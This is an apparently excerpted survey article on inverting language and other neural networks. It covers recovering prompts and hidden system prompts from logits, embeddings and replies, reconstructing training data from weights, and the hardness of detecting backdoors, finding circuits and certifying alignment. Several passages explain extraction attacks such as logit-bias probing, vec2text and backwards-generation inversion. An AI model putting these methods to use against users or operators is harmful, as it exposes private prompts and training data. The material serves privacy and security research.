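The observer can work out the probabilities even if the service doesn't show them all. Suppose it reveals only the most likely token and its probability, but lets users raise any token's score. The observer can find the smallest increase that puts a token in first place, then use it to calculate that token's original probability. Some providers had removed this option by 2025, which blocks the method.

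Exact probabilities for a single step therefore almost surely identify the prompt, just as the last vector does, but decoding them is harder. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues introduced a method that trains a second network to translate one step's probabilities into text. On a set of instructions given to Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 17 per cent of prompts exactly. Nazir and colleagues' more compact version recovered 24 per cent from one step, and 51 per cent when they let the model continue writing and used the probabilities from 64 steps.

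If the first list of probabilities already identifies the prompt, the later lists add no new information about it, because the model always chose its most likely token and so the prompt determined every later step. The later lists improve recovery by making the same information easier to decode, since models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts as they write. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable when the model wrote "fear".

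Success also depended on the model and the kind of text. With 32 steps, the same method exactly recovered 45 per cent of prompts for Llama 2 Chat but 33 per cent for Llama 3 Instruct. With 64 steps, it exactly recovered 60 per cent of programming requests to Llama 2 Chat and 13 per cent of prompts from a collection of conversations. The inverting network had not seen either set in training. System prompts, the hidden instructions that a company adds before a user's text, were much harder to recover. They scored 34 to 38 on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100, compared with 89 for the ordinary instructions. Nazir and colleagues suggest that companies train their models not to reveal system prompts.

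### Embeddings

Companies often store embeddings in search databases, and some assume that this protects the original texts. An embedding from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small has 1,536 numbers, more than enough to tell short texts apart, but the model may still discard details that don't matter for searching. The injectivity theorem doesn't rule this out, because many embeddings come from networks other than the decoder-only language models it covers.

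Morris and colleagues also developed the best-known attack on embeddings, vec2text, in 2023. One network writes a first guess from the embedding. The attacker computes the guess's embedding, and a second network uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess. Repeating this brings the text closer to the original. The attacker must be able to compute embeddings but doesn't need the weights of the model that produces them. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that the strongest setting in the 2023 study recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly.

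Elaasar and Lopes trained the same attack on two commercial models and an older open one. They allowed up to five corrections and tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category. The table shows the share of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring differences in capital letters and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 24.5% | 47.4% |
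| mistral-embed (Mistral) | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base (open) | 11.1% | 14.8% |

These rates are much lower than 92 per cent, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. GTR-base was one of the models in the 2023 study, and it had the lowest rates here. Differences in the test texts and the attack's settings probably explain much of the gap. The health-related texts may have been easier to recover because many begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". They were questions, not clinical notes, so the result is weak evidence about medical records. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, but the attacker could then reuse it on any embedding from that model.

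*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two newer attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN (2025) uses a small number of leaked embeddings to learn a linear map from the victim's vectors to those of the attacker's own model, which already has a trained decoder. Zero2Text (2026) needs no training in advance. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings seem closest to the target.

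A common defence is to add random noise to embeddings before storing or sharing them. The noise removes information, but the original text may still be the only plausible text whose embedding is close to the noisy one. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trains a network on noisy embeddings alone to remove the noise, then inverts the denoised embeddings. It finds that simple Gaussian noise may not be enough to protect the text.

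### Generated text

An observer who sees only the reply has the least information. If the reply is "Yes", the prompt could have been "Is 7 a prime number?", "Is Paris in France?" or "Should I see a doctor about this rash?" No algorithm can tell which, because all three lead to the same reply. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts but only 50,257 one-token replies. If the model always picks its most likely token, at least one reply must therefore follow from more than 10⁴² different prompts.

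Information about the prompt is lost when the model chooses a token. The model may give "Yes" a probability of 0.97 after one question and 0.91 after another, and the full lists of probabilities almost surely differ, but the reply to both is "Yes". If the model chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, one prompt can also lead to many replies. An observer can then only estimate which prompts are likely.

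A longer reply often repeats much of the prompt. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to generate text backwards. They generated text with the target model, Qwen3-0.6B, starting from every token in its vocabulary. They then reversed these texts and trained a new model of the same design on them to predict each preceding token. After further training on 400 real prompts and their replies, the new model could start at the end of a reply and continue backwards into the prompt.

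Suhail and colleagues' method produced seven different prompts for one reply about finding out competitors' prices. One was identical to the original, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?", but someone who had only the reply couldn't know which of the seven was right. Running the recovered prompts through the target model generally gave replies similar to the original ones. Suhail and colleagues count this as success because they aim to find any prompt that produces a similar reply.

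The reported exact-match score on 100 test prompts is 64.8 per cent. This score probably reflects matches between individual tokens. It can't be the share of prompts recovered completely, because each of those would score 100 for token overlap, which would make the average overlap at least 64.8, and the reported average is only 63.6. When the same backwards model received replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, its exact-match score fell to 17 per cent, although the recovered prompts were still similar in meaning to the originals.

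*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that someone who intercepts a user's conversation may see only one reply, while a chatbot's user can ask many questions and collect replies that all depend on the same system prompt. Each reply can rule out some of the remaining candidate prompts, so even a long series of "Yes" and "No" answers can reveal a great deal if the questions are different. Suhail and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses about 64 replies per hidden prompt and mostly recovers the prompt's meaning, not its exact words.

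## Can training examples be recovered from a trained network?

Recovering training examples, unlike recovering a prompt, means inverting the training procedure, which turns a data set into a list of *parameters* (the network's weights and constants). Many different data sets can lead to the same parameters.

Different training sets can produce the same model, as fitting a straight line by least squares shows. The method picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data. The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the line y = x, and so do (0, 0) and (3, 3), or a thousand points anywhere on that line. Someone who knows the line and the fitting method still can't tell which points produced it. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, uses a similar pair of data sets and complains that researchers tend to blame a failed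 reconstruction on the method when the cause may be the model.

The least-squares line depends on the data only through the number of points and the sums of x, y, x² and xy. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. Data sets with the same totals give the same line, so an attacker can learn at most these totals from it. Wynne's general result likewise links what an attacker can recover to the features of the data that the model uses. A network may have millions of parameters, compared with a line's two, so it can hold much more information about the data.

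### An equation that links the weights to the data

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered training images from the weights of classifiers with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A network with parameters θ gives the output Φ(θ; x) on input x, and the sign of that output is the predicted class. Training reduces the sum of log(1 + e^(−yΦ(θ; x))) over the training examples, where y is the correct label for x.

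This error never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every example correctly, larger weights still reduce it, because they make every output larger. (In a two-layer network without constants, doubling all the weights multiplies the output by four.) The weights therefore keep growing, but their proportions settle down. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and separately Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, proved where the proportions end up for ReLU networks of this kind, if gradient descent takes infinitely small steps and at some point classifies all the examples correctly by a sufficient margin. Up to a common scale, the parameters approach a solution of

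θ = λ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + λₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ).

Here

- xᵢ is a training example and yᵢ is its label;
- ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient, a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the output for xᵢ changes when that parameter changes;
- λᵢ is a coefficient that is never negative, and is zero unless xᵢ is *on the margin*, meaning that no example has an output closer to zero.

The parameters are a weighted sum of the gradients at the examples nearest to the decision boundary, and the other examples contribute nothing to the sum.

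A network with two inputs, a and b, is small enough to check by hand:

Φ = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a).

The network's first unit has input weights (1, 0) and output weight 1, and its second has input weights (−1, 0) and output weight −1. Suppose the training examples were (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. When a unit is on, the gradient for its input weights is the example times the output weight, and the gradient for its output weight is the unit's output. When the unit is off, both gradients are zero. The first example turns on only the first unit, where its gradients are (1, 0) and 1, the same as that unit's parameters. The second example turns on only the second unit, where its gradients, multiplied by the label −1, are (−1, 0) and −1, again the same as the unit's parameters. The equation therefore holds with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. In general, a first-layer unit's weights are a weighted sum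 of the examples that turn it on.

An attacker who has θ can search for the examples. Haim and colleagues start with random candidates, at least twice as many as the examples they expect, and give half of them each label. They use gradient descent to adjust the candidates and coefficients so that the right-hand side of the equation gets closer to θ. They also penalize negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. Surplus candidates are harmless because their coefficients can shrink to zero or they can duplicate other candidates.

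Having more equations than unknowns gives some hope of recovering the training examples, though it doesn't guarantee a single solution because the equations aren't linear. There is one equation per parameter, and each example adds one unknown for each of its numbers, plus one for its coefficient. In one experiment, Haim and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 500 colour images of 3,072 numbers each, which gives about 4.07 million equations and at most 1.54 million unknowns. With more than 1,325 images on the margin, the unknowns would outnumber the equations.

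In a first test, with 20 points on a circle, the search recovered every point with some noise. Haim and colleagues also tried inverting the network, by looking for inputs with an extremely high or low output, but found only 7 of the 20. On images, inversion produced blurred composites of a class. The gradient equation yielded dozens of slightly noisy but recognisable training images from classifiers trained on 500 images (animals and vehicles, or odd and even digits).

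The conditions favoured recovery. The networks started from very small first-layer weights and went through the training data a million times. Haim and colleagues also ran the search 100 times with different settings, which gave 100,000 candidates per network, and picked the best by comparing them with the real training images. An attacker doesn't have those images and would need another way to tell good candidates from noise.

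*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to other measures of error. But according to *ImpMIA* (2025), all the attacks in this family work only for data sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly for plain feedforward networks.

### False data sets that fit equally well

Haim and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know why their search found real images, since nothing guaranteed a unique solution. In *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that the solution is often far from unique.

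In the two-input network above, we can replace the example (1, 0) with two examples, (1, 5) and (1, −5), with the same label and a coefficient of ½ each. Their average is (1, 0), so the first unit's input weights are still (1, 0). Both have a = 1, so the unit's output and its output weight also stay the same. Splitting the other example in the same way gives four points that lie on the margin and together satisfy the equation exactly, although none of them was in the training data. The same construction works with much larger numbers, such as a million, in place of 5.

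This works whenever the training examples don't span the whole input space, because some direction is then at right angles to all of them. The first-layer weights are sums of examples, so they are at right angles to that direction as well, and moving an example along it changes nothing that the network computes. Refael and colleagues conclude that, for two-layer ReLU networks that satisfy the equation exactly, there are false data sets at any distance from the real one. Any data set with fewer examples than input numbers meets the condition. The 500 colour images, with 3,072 numbers each, certainly do. (Haim and colleagues used three layers, but the argument about right angles works for those as well.)

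If two examples have the same label and activation pattern, a weighted average of them can also replace both and fit the equation equally well. For instance, (2.5, 2) with coefficient 4 can replace (1, 2) with coefficient 1 and (3, 2) with coefficient 3, because both versions give the weighted total (10, 8). Within one activation pattern a ReLU network is linear, so only such totals affect the weights.

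Outside knowledge can rule out many of the false data sets. Suppose b is the brightness of a corner pixel that is black in every training image. An attacker who knows that brightness can't be negative will reject (1, −5). Haim and colleagues used this kind of knowledge when they penalised pixel values outside the permitted range and started the search at a suitable scale. Knowing the range doesn't rule out merged images, however, because the average of two images within the range is also within it.

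Refael and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, in 784 dimensions, and started the search at various distances from the origin. Every run satisfied the equation about equally well, with errors between 330 and 332 on their scale, but the reconstructions were worse the further the starting distance was from 1. They then trained Haim and colleagues' three-layer network on colour images after adding a constant to every pixel, without telling the attacker. When the constant was 0.5, the search recovered only vague features of a few images, and when it was 5, the search failed entirely. Many results looked like averages of several training images, as the merging argument predicts.

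They suggest a secret shift as a defence, but admit that an attacker might be able to work out the shift from the network. They have not shown that the defence is secure.

Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions when the attacker knew the range of the pixels. Refael and colleagues say that better-trained networks are less vulnerable, but their claim is about how far false solutions can be from the true data when the attacker has no prior knowledge of it. For data that don't span the space, that guaranteed distance is inversely proportional to the remaining error in the equation, so halving the error doubles the distance. More training can therefore make the true images easier to find from a good starting point and also let false ones lie further from them. Neither result shows which effect is stronger for an attacker with some rough knowledge of the data.

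### Conditions for a unique answer

In *Data Reconstruction*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask when the gradient equation has only one solution. They use a two-layer network in which each hidden unit outputs tᵏ instead of ReLU, where t is the unit's weighted sum. With k = 1, the equation determines only the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label and coefficient. With k = 2, it determines only sums of products of pairs of coordinates. If all the examples have the same label and coefficient, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same network as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). In both sets, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 1, the squares of the second coordinates add up to 1, and the products of the first and second coordinates add up to 0.

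Cubes distinguish the two cases, because the first coordinates' cubes add up to 1 in one and −0.296 in the other. Shen and colleagues prove that for k = 3 or more, the equation almost surely determines every example on the margin, provided that the examples are linearly independent and have length 1, and that the units' weights are varied enough. For k = 3 and images of 784 pixels, the last condition requires at least 784 × 785 / 2 = 307,720 hidden units. Since each unit's weights are again a sum of examples, this condition can hold only if the examples on the margin span the whole input space. The theorem about arbitrarily distant false data sets excludes that case, so the two theorems would be compatible even if they concerned the same kind of unit.

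Even if the equation had only one solution, an attack would still have to find it. When the search gets stuck, Shen and colleagues split a candidate in two, in a direction that reduces the error. The same operation produces false data sets. They tested splitting on sets of 100 images with an attack by Noel Loo and colleagues, which also uses the network's initial weights. Of 25 images that they selected for good reconstructions, the reconstructions of 21 improved, both for colour photographs and for digits. In tests of the original attack, without splitting, on 500 images, the candidates at first grew more like the training images. They then grew less like them, even though the error in the equation kept falling, which supports Refael and colleagues' warning.

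*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves that recovery is possible in a different setting. The network has a fixed random first layer, and training adjusts only the second. The attacker knows the first layer and the initial weights, and all the examples have the same known length. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability each training example has a reconstruction closer to it than the minimum distance the theorem assumes between any two training examples.

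Knowing the length greatly narrows the possibilities. In the two-input example, it would rule out (1, 5) and (1, −5), which are longer than 1. The theorem covers bounded units such as tanh, not ReLU, and the width it requires grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of examples. It also assumes that the attacker solves the search problem exactly, and does not guarantee that gradient descent will do so.

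In their experiments, they go beyond these assumptions and train ReLU networks in which every layer changes. They use the change in the first-layer weights to find the subspace that contains the data. For 100 colour images, this reduces the number of unknown pixel coordinates from 307,200 to 10,000. On artificial data, the method needed a network only about half as wide to recover the examples. It also gave reasonable reconstructions of sets of 10 or 100 colour images from two-layer and five-layer networks.

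| Work | Network | What the attacker knows besides the final weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues | three layers, ReLU | range of pixel values | dozens of 500 images recovered, no guarantee |
| Refael and colleagues | two layers, ReLU | nothing about the data | false data sets at any distance, if the data don't span the space |
| Shen and colleagues | two layers, third or higher powers | examples have length 1 | examples on the margin are unique, if the network is wide enough and they are linearly independent |
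| Tansley and colleagues | random first layer, only the second trained | first layer, initial weights, length of the examples | approximate recovery of every example, if the network is wide enough |

The three theorems are consistent with one another. For ordinary ReLU networks, the only guarantees of recovery are for very simple data. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) considers two-layer networks that take a single number as input, whose graph is a line with kinks. It proves that where the graph is flat at the margin, a training example must lie at one of two neighbouring kinks. The paper describes recovering the whole data set, even with one input, as much harder in general, "if possible at all".

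### Memorised text and other outputs

An attacker without the weights has to work from outputs, which can be enough for some simpler models. *Kernel methods* predict by measuring the similarity between a new input and each training example, multiplying each similarity by that example's coefficient, and adding up the results. Every output therefore gives an equation that the training data must satisfy. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) reconstructs training images from such outputs.

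Language models can leak training data more directly, by writing it out. If a model has memorised a passage, the opening words may be enough to make it continue with the rest, including any names, phone numbers or email addresses. This kind of retrieval only requires running the model forwards, so the difficulty of inverting the network doesn't prevent it. But retrieval can't produce a complete list of the training data, because a passage that one prompt fails to bring out may appear after another. The attacker must also distinguish memorised text from text that the model has made up.

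That last task is a form of *membership inference*, deciding whether a given example was in the training data. It is easier than reconstruction because the attacker is given the example. *ImpMIA* uses the gradient equation to infer membership. An attacker who has the weights and a pool of candidate examples can calculate every gradient in the equation. Only the coefficients remain unknown, and the equation is linear in them. The attack selects the candidates that best fit the equation.

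An attacker with a sufficiently reliable membership test can also reconstruct the training data, if they have a list of everything it might contain. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, prove this for any learning method. The attacker lists N = n²/δ candidates, where n is the number of training examples and δ is the risk of failure the attacker will accept. The training examples come at random from this list. The attacker tests every candidate and keeps those that pass.

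For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates. If the test detects half of the training examples, the attacker recovers about 500. To avoid false alarms, the test can accept only about one in 10 billion candidates that weren't in the training data, which gives an average of 0.01 false alarms for the whole list. A test with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand may be quite accurate on single examples, but it is useless for reconstruction because it would accept about 100,000 wrong candidates along with the 500 right ones.

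Testing the whole list takes too long if there are exponentially many possible examples. Levi and Dagan avoid this by dividing the examples into a manageable number of categories and constructing one candidate from each. They apply the idea to estimating an average, which is a simple convex problem. If a method is accurate for every distribution of data and uses about as few examples as possible, then for some distribution an attacker can recover a constant fraction of its training examples in polynomial time.

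In both results, the attacker designs the distribution and knows the parameters that generated the data. The results show that accuracy in every possible situation requires giving up some privacy, but they don't show that an attacker can reconstruct the photographs or medical records used to train a particular network. Training a neural network also isn't a convex problem.

### Is reconstruction NP-hard?

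A *random forest*, another kind of model, is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts examples by a series of yes/no questions. Common software stores how many training examples of each class reached each point in each tree. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether any data set matches these counts is NP-complete.

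The proof reduces 3-SAT to this problem by making one tree per clause. Each tree tests the clause's three variables, so it has eight end points, one for each combination of values. The example count is 1 at the seven end points that make the clause true and 0 at the eighth. Another tree forces one example to pass through all the clause trees, so its values must satisfy the whole formula. Six dummy examples per clause fill the remaining places.

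Even so, Ferry and colleagues reconstructed real data sets almost completely with a standard constraint solver when every tree used all the examples. They still recovered most of the data when each tree used a random sample of the examples, which is a common default. NP-hardness gave little protection here, as with many trained networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that adding noise to the counts can help, because the attacker must then infer the noise as well as the data.

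A literature search found no proof that reconstructing a neural network's training data is NP-hard. A related result concerns the opposite problem, finding the weights when the data are known. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) shows that finding weights with an error below a given threshold is as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers.

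An algorithm can decide whether any data set satisfies the gradient equation, at least for ReLU networks with exactly specified weights, so undecidability isn't the obstacle. If any data set satisfies the equation, then one with no more examples than the network has parameters does too, by Constantin Carathéodory's theorem about sums with non-negative coefficients. For each number of examples up to that limit, and each choice of their activation patterns, the equation becomes a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, and Tarski's algorithm can decide whether that system has a solution.

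An attacker who has a trained network knows that some data set produced it, but other data sets may fit the same weights. This non-uniqueness is the known barrier to recovering the training data, and the attacker can't determine which data set is real by using more computing power.

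## What can outputs reveal about a network's internal behaviour?

People who rely on a network usually want to know what it will do on inputs that nobody has tried, and sometimes also how it arrives at its outputs. Even a complete list of outputs can't answer the second question. For example, two small networks can compute the larger of two numbers a and b in different ways:

a + ReLU(b − a) and b + ReLU(a − b).

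On the input (3, 1), the ReLU unit outputs 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, but both networks output 3. They also agree on every other input, so no amount of computing power would let an observer tell from the outputs which network produced them. The complete set of a network's outputs would show how it responds to untried inputs, but an observer has seen only part of that set.

### Agreement on every test

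Consider the network

y = ReLU(x − 7) − 2 · ReLU(x − 7.5) + ReLU(x − 8).

This network outputs 0 on every whole number, just like a network that always outputs 0, but at x = 7.5 it outputs 0.5. Multiplying its output weights by a million would raise that to 500,000 and leave the outputs on whole numbers unchanged. A spike like this can fit between two numbers in any finite list a tester tries.

Restricting each input to zero or one doesn't help much if there are many inputs. With 100 inputs, ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ − 99) outputs 1 only if every input is 1. A trillion random tests would have less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of including that combination.

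Testing can still support a statistical claim. If a network passes 3,000 random tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, as long as future inputs come from the same source as the tests. But this does not protect against someone who knows an input that causes a failure and submits it deliberately.

### Comparing two known networks

An engineer who compresses a network to run it on a phone may want proof that the smaller version computes the same function. The engineer knows the weights of both networks, so the question is decidable, but for ReLU networks it is co-NP-complete. As with safety, a single input on which the networks give different outputs disproves equivalence, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof for every pair that is equivalent.

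In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Adrian Wurm gives a short proof of hardness, using a network that counts the true clauses of a 3-SAT formula. For an input z that stands for the variable a, the literal "a" gets the value 2z − 1 and "not a" gets 1 − 2z, with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. A clause's value is the sum of its literals' values, again with a maximum of 1. If T is the sum of the clause values and m is the number of clauses, the network outputs

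ReLU(T − m + 1).

When every input is 0 or 1, T is the number of true clauses, so the output is 1 if the whole formula is true and 0 otherwise. Rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers T, so they can't produce a nonzero output if the formula is never true. In that case the network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0, and otherwise it is not.

The same approach can determine whether part of the input affects the output. For example, a bank might want to know whether applicants' postcodes affect the output of its loan network. It can take two copies of the network, give them the same inputs except for the postcode, and ask whether their outputs always agree. Wurm shows that this problem is co-NP-complete too. He adds that an exact test is too strict for trained networks, which will usually fail it by a margin too small to matter. The bank could instead ask whether changing the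 postcode can ever move the output by more than a given amount. This question still covers all pairs of inputs, so it remains in co-NP.

Changing the postcode is a simple example of an *invariant*, a change to the input that leaves the output the same. *The Complexity of Explaining Neural Networks Through (group) Invariants* (Ensign, Neville and colleagues, 2017) proves that several questions about invariants are NP-hard to answer, even approximately, for any universal architecture.

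### A trigger that works on every input

A network with a *backdoor* gives the label an attacker chose when its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and otherwise behaves normally. Detecting a backdoor is Σ₂ᴾ-complete when the pattern's values come from a finite list. This is one level above comparing two networks in the polynomial hierarchy, because we have to decide whether *there is* a pattern that works *for all* images.

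It is easier to check that a certain image makes a network fail than to check that a certain pattern is a trigger. For the image, we can run the network on it and see. The claim about the pattern covers all images that contain it, so running the network on a million of them isn't enough, and checking the claim is itself a verification problem. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels, each black or white, has only 512 possible patterns, so 512 verification runs would be enough to check them all, but a patch of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰.

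Wurm's reduction uses a formula whose variables fall into two groups. The trigger sets one group and the rest of the image sets the other. Take

(u or v) and (u or not v),

where the trigger sets u. The network's score for the ordinary label is the number of true clauses, and its score for the attacker's label is always 1.5. If u is 0, exactly one clause is true whether v is 0 or 1, so the attacker's label wins on every image. If u is 1, both clauses are true and the ordinary label wins. So 0 is a trigger and 1 isn't. In general, a trigger is a way of setting the first group so that nothing in the second group can make the formula true.

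The proof depends on the finite list of values. If u could be ½, the network would count both "u" and "not u" as false. The single clause (u or not u) is always true, so neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger, but ½ would appear to be one. Nobody knows whether the problem is equally hard when the trigger can contain any real numbers. Some detection programs search for triggers by adjusting continuous values with gradients. Wurm suggests searching this way may explain why they sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that don't match anything an attacker planted.

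Finding a real trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. For example, if the trigger is a patch big enough to hold a picture of a cat, "cat" may be a reasonable label for every image that contains the patch. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, attackers can also plant some kinds of behaviour that are infeasible to detect.

### Finding the circuit behind an output

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain a network by examining its weights and hidden units. They often look for a *circuit*, a small set of units responsible for a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in feedforward networks.

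A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other units are removed. Suppose a network has five hidden units, which contribute 8, 5, 4, −3 and −2 to its output on some input, for a total of 12. The units that contribute 8 and 4 are sufficient for this input, because the other three cancel out.

In this example, a smaller circuit gives exactly the same output if and only if some of the contributions add up to zero, and deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to zero is an NP-complete problem. That problem is easy when the numbers are small, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even when the weights, the number of layers, the number of inputs and outputs, and the circuit itself are all small. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm for this problem can confine the exponential part of its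 running time to these quantities.

The table lists several of their results for a single input, or for a given set of inputs.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Are some k units, or fewer, sufficient? | NP-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete |
| Can removing at most k units change the output? | NP-complete |
| Can fixing at most k units at a given value change the output? | NP-complete |
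| Can copying the values of at most k units from one input make the network treat other inputs like that one? | NP-complete |
| Does the output stay the same whichever k units, or fewer, we remove from a given set? | co-NP-complete |
| Which units respond strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every other example? | polynomial time |
| Which circuit is sufficient and contains at least one unit that it can't do without? | polynomial time |

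Units that respond to a concept are easy to find by running the network on the examples and recording every unit's value. The circuit in the last question in the table, which Adolfi and colleagues call *quasi-minimal*, is easy to find because it has to meet such weak requirements. One method is to remove the units one at a time and keep those that were left when the output was last correct. In the example, removing the units that contribute 5, −3, −2, 4 and 8, in that order, gives the outputs 7, 10, 12, 8 and 0. The last correct output is 12, when the units that contribute 4 and 8 are left, and removing the next unit breaks the circuit. The method always gives a correct answer, but that answer may not explain anything. If we remove the units that contribute 8 and 4 first, the output is never 12 again, so the method returns the whole network.

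Accepting a circuit that is somewhat too large doesn't help in the worst case. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest sufficient circuit, and ones that can come within any percentage we choose. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, including those that are right with high probability on every instance. They leave for future work whether accepting a circuit whose output is only close to the network's helps.

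All these questions are harder to answer reliably when the circuit must work on more than one input. On a second input, the five units might contribute 8, 1, 4, −3 and −2. The network's output is then 8, but the two-unit circuit still gives 12. Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is a small circuit that works on every possible input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Like trigger detection, this problem has the form "there is some X such that, for all Y, a condition holds". They think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the researchers' data but not elsewhere.

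Some of the hard questions may still be manageable in practice. Researchers can translate the NP-complete ones into logical formulas and use SAT solvers. To check whether an output stays the same whichever units they remove from a set of 20, they can try all 2²⁰ combinations, which takes about a million runs. A popular automated method, by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, tests components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but Adolfi and colleagues point out that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain both its successes and the unnecessary units in some of its circuits.

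These are worst-case results, and trained networks may have internal structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that possibility but believe the evidence so far is against it. Guarantees can still be possible in particular cases even when the general problem is hard, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to provide them for automated circuit discovery.

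### Arguments from Rice's theorem

Several authors have used Rice's theorem to argue that understanding or checking AI systems is impossible. The theorem doesn't directly cover questions about a network's circuits, since two networks can compute the same function with different hidden units. It can apply to what a network will do, or would do after somebody changed it. Even then, the argument works only if the systems can imitate any program.

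Neuroscientists have only informal notions of what it means to understand a brain circuit. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) propose a formal definition based on the idea that someone who understands a radio can fix it. They model a circuit as a finite network of nodes. At each step, every node computes a new value from its own value, the values of the nodes connected to it, and at most one symbol of the input. An *intervention* changes what one node computes at one moment. To have reverse-engineered the circuit, a scientist must provide a program that takes a description of the desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that produces it. The program must be short, so that it can't store a copy of the circuit and try every set of interventions.

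For example, a node might read a string of bits and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Someone who understands this can flip the circuit's answer for every string by reversing the node's result once, at the first step.

Gurushankar and Grover use Rice's theorem to show that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can reverse-engineer every circuit in this sense. Their definition allows inputs of any length and lets each node store any real number. A finite number of nodes can then simulate any program, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks. But if each node has only finitely many possible values, the circuit is a finite-state machine, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Gurushankar and Grover also reverse-engineer several simple circuits to show that it is sometimes possible.

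In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply Rice's theorem to AI. They assume we already have a *judge*, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. They argue that, even then, no algorithm can act as a verifier that determines, for any AI system, whether all its outputs are acceptable. Their informal argument is the one used for Rice's theorem, in which a program runs the supposed verifier on its own code and then behaves so that the verifier's answer is wrong.

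The program has to run the verifier to fool it. A feedforward network that performs a trillion operations can't run a verifier that needs 10⁵⁰ steps, so the argument doesn't rule out a verifier that works for all networks of that size. Melo and colleagues agree that alignment is decidable for feedforward networks, though trying every input would usually take far too long. They object that checking a finite computer requires a much larger one, which would itself need checking, and so on. But the larger computer only has to run one verification program correctly, and people can prove that program correct without a method that works for all programs.

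### Is certification impossible for finite networks?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, treats finite and unbounded systems separately. Ideally, a verifier would be

- *sound*, meaning that it never approves a misaligned system;
- *complete*, meaning that it never rejects an aligned one;
- *tractable*, meaning that it runs in polynomial time.

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be all three. For systems that can imitate any program, this follows from Rice's theorem. For feedforward ReLU networks, it follows from the hardness of verification, assuming that P ≠ NP. Agarwal notes that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision are not unbounded in the sense that Rice's theorem requires, so only the hardness argument applies to them.

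That argument is sound for properties such as "no permitted input leads to an output above 1". But Agarwal claims that it holds for every non-trivial alignment property, and ReLU networks have no counterpart to Rice's theorem that would support such a general claim. For example, "outputs a positive number on the input 0" is a non-trivial semantic property, yet we can decide it by running the network once, so hardness has to be proved separately for each property.

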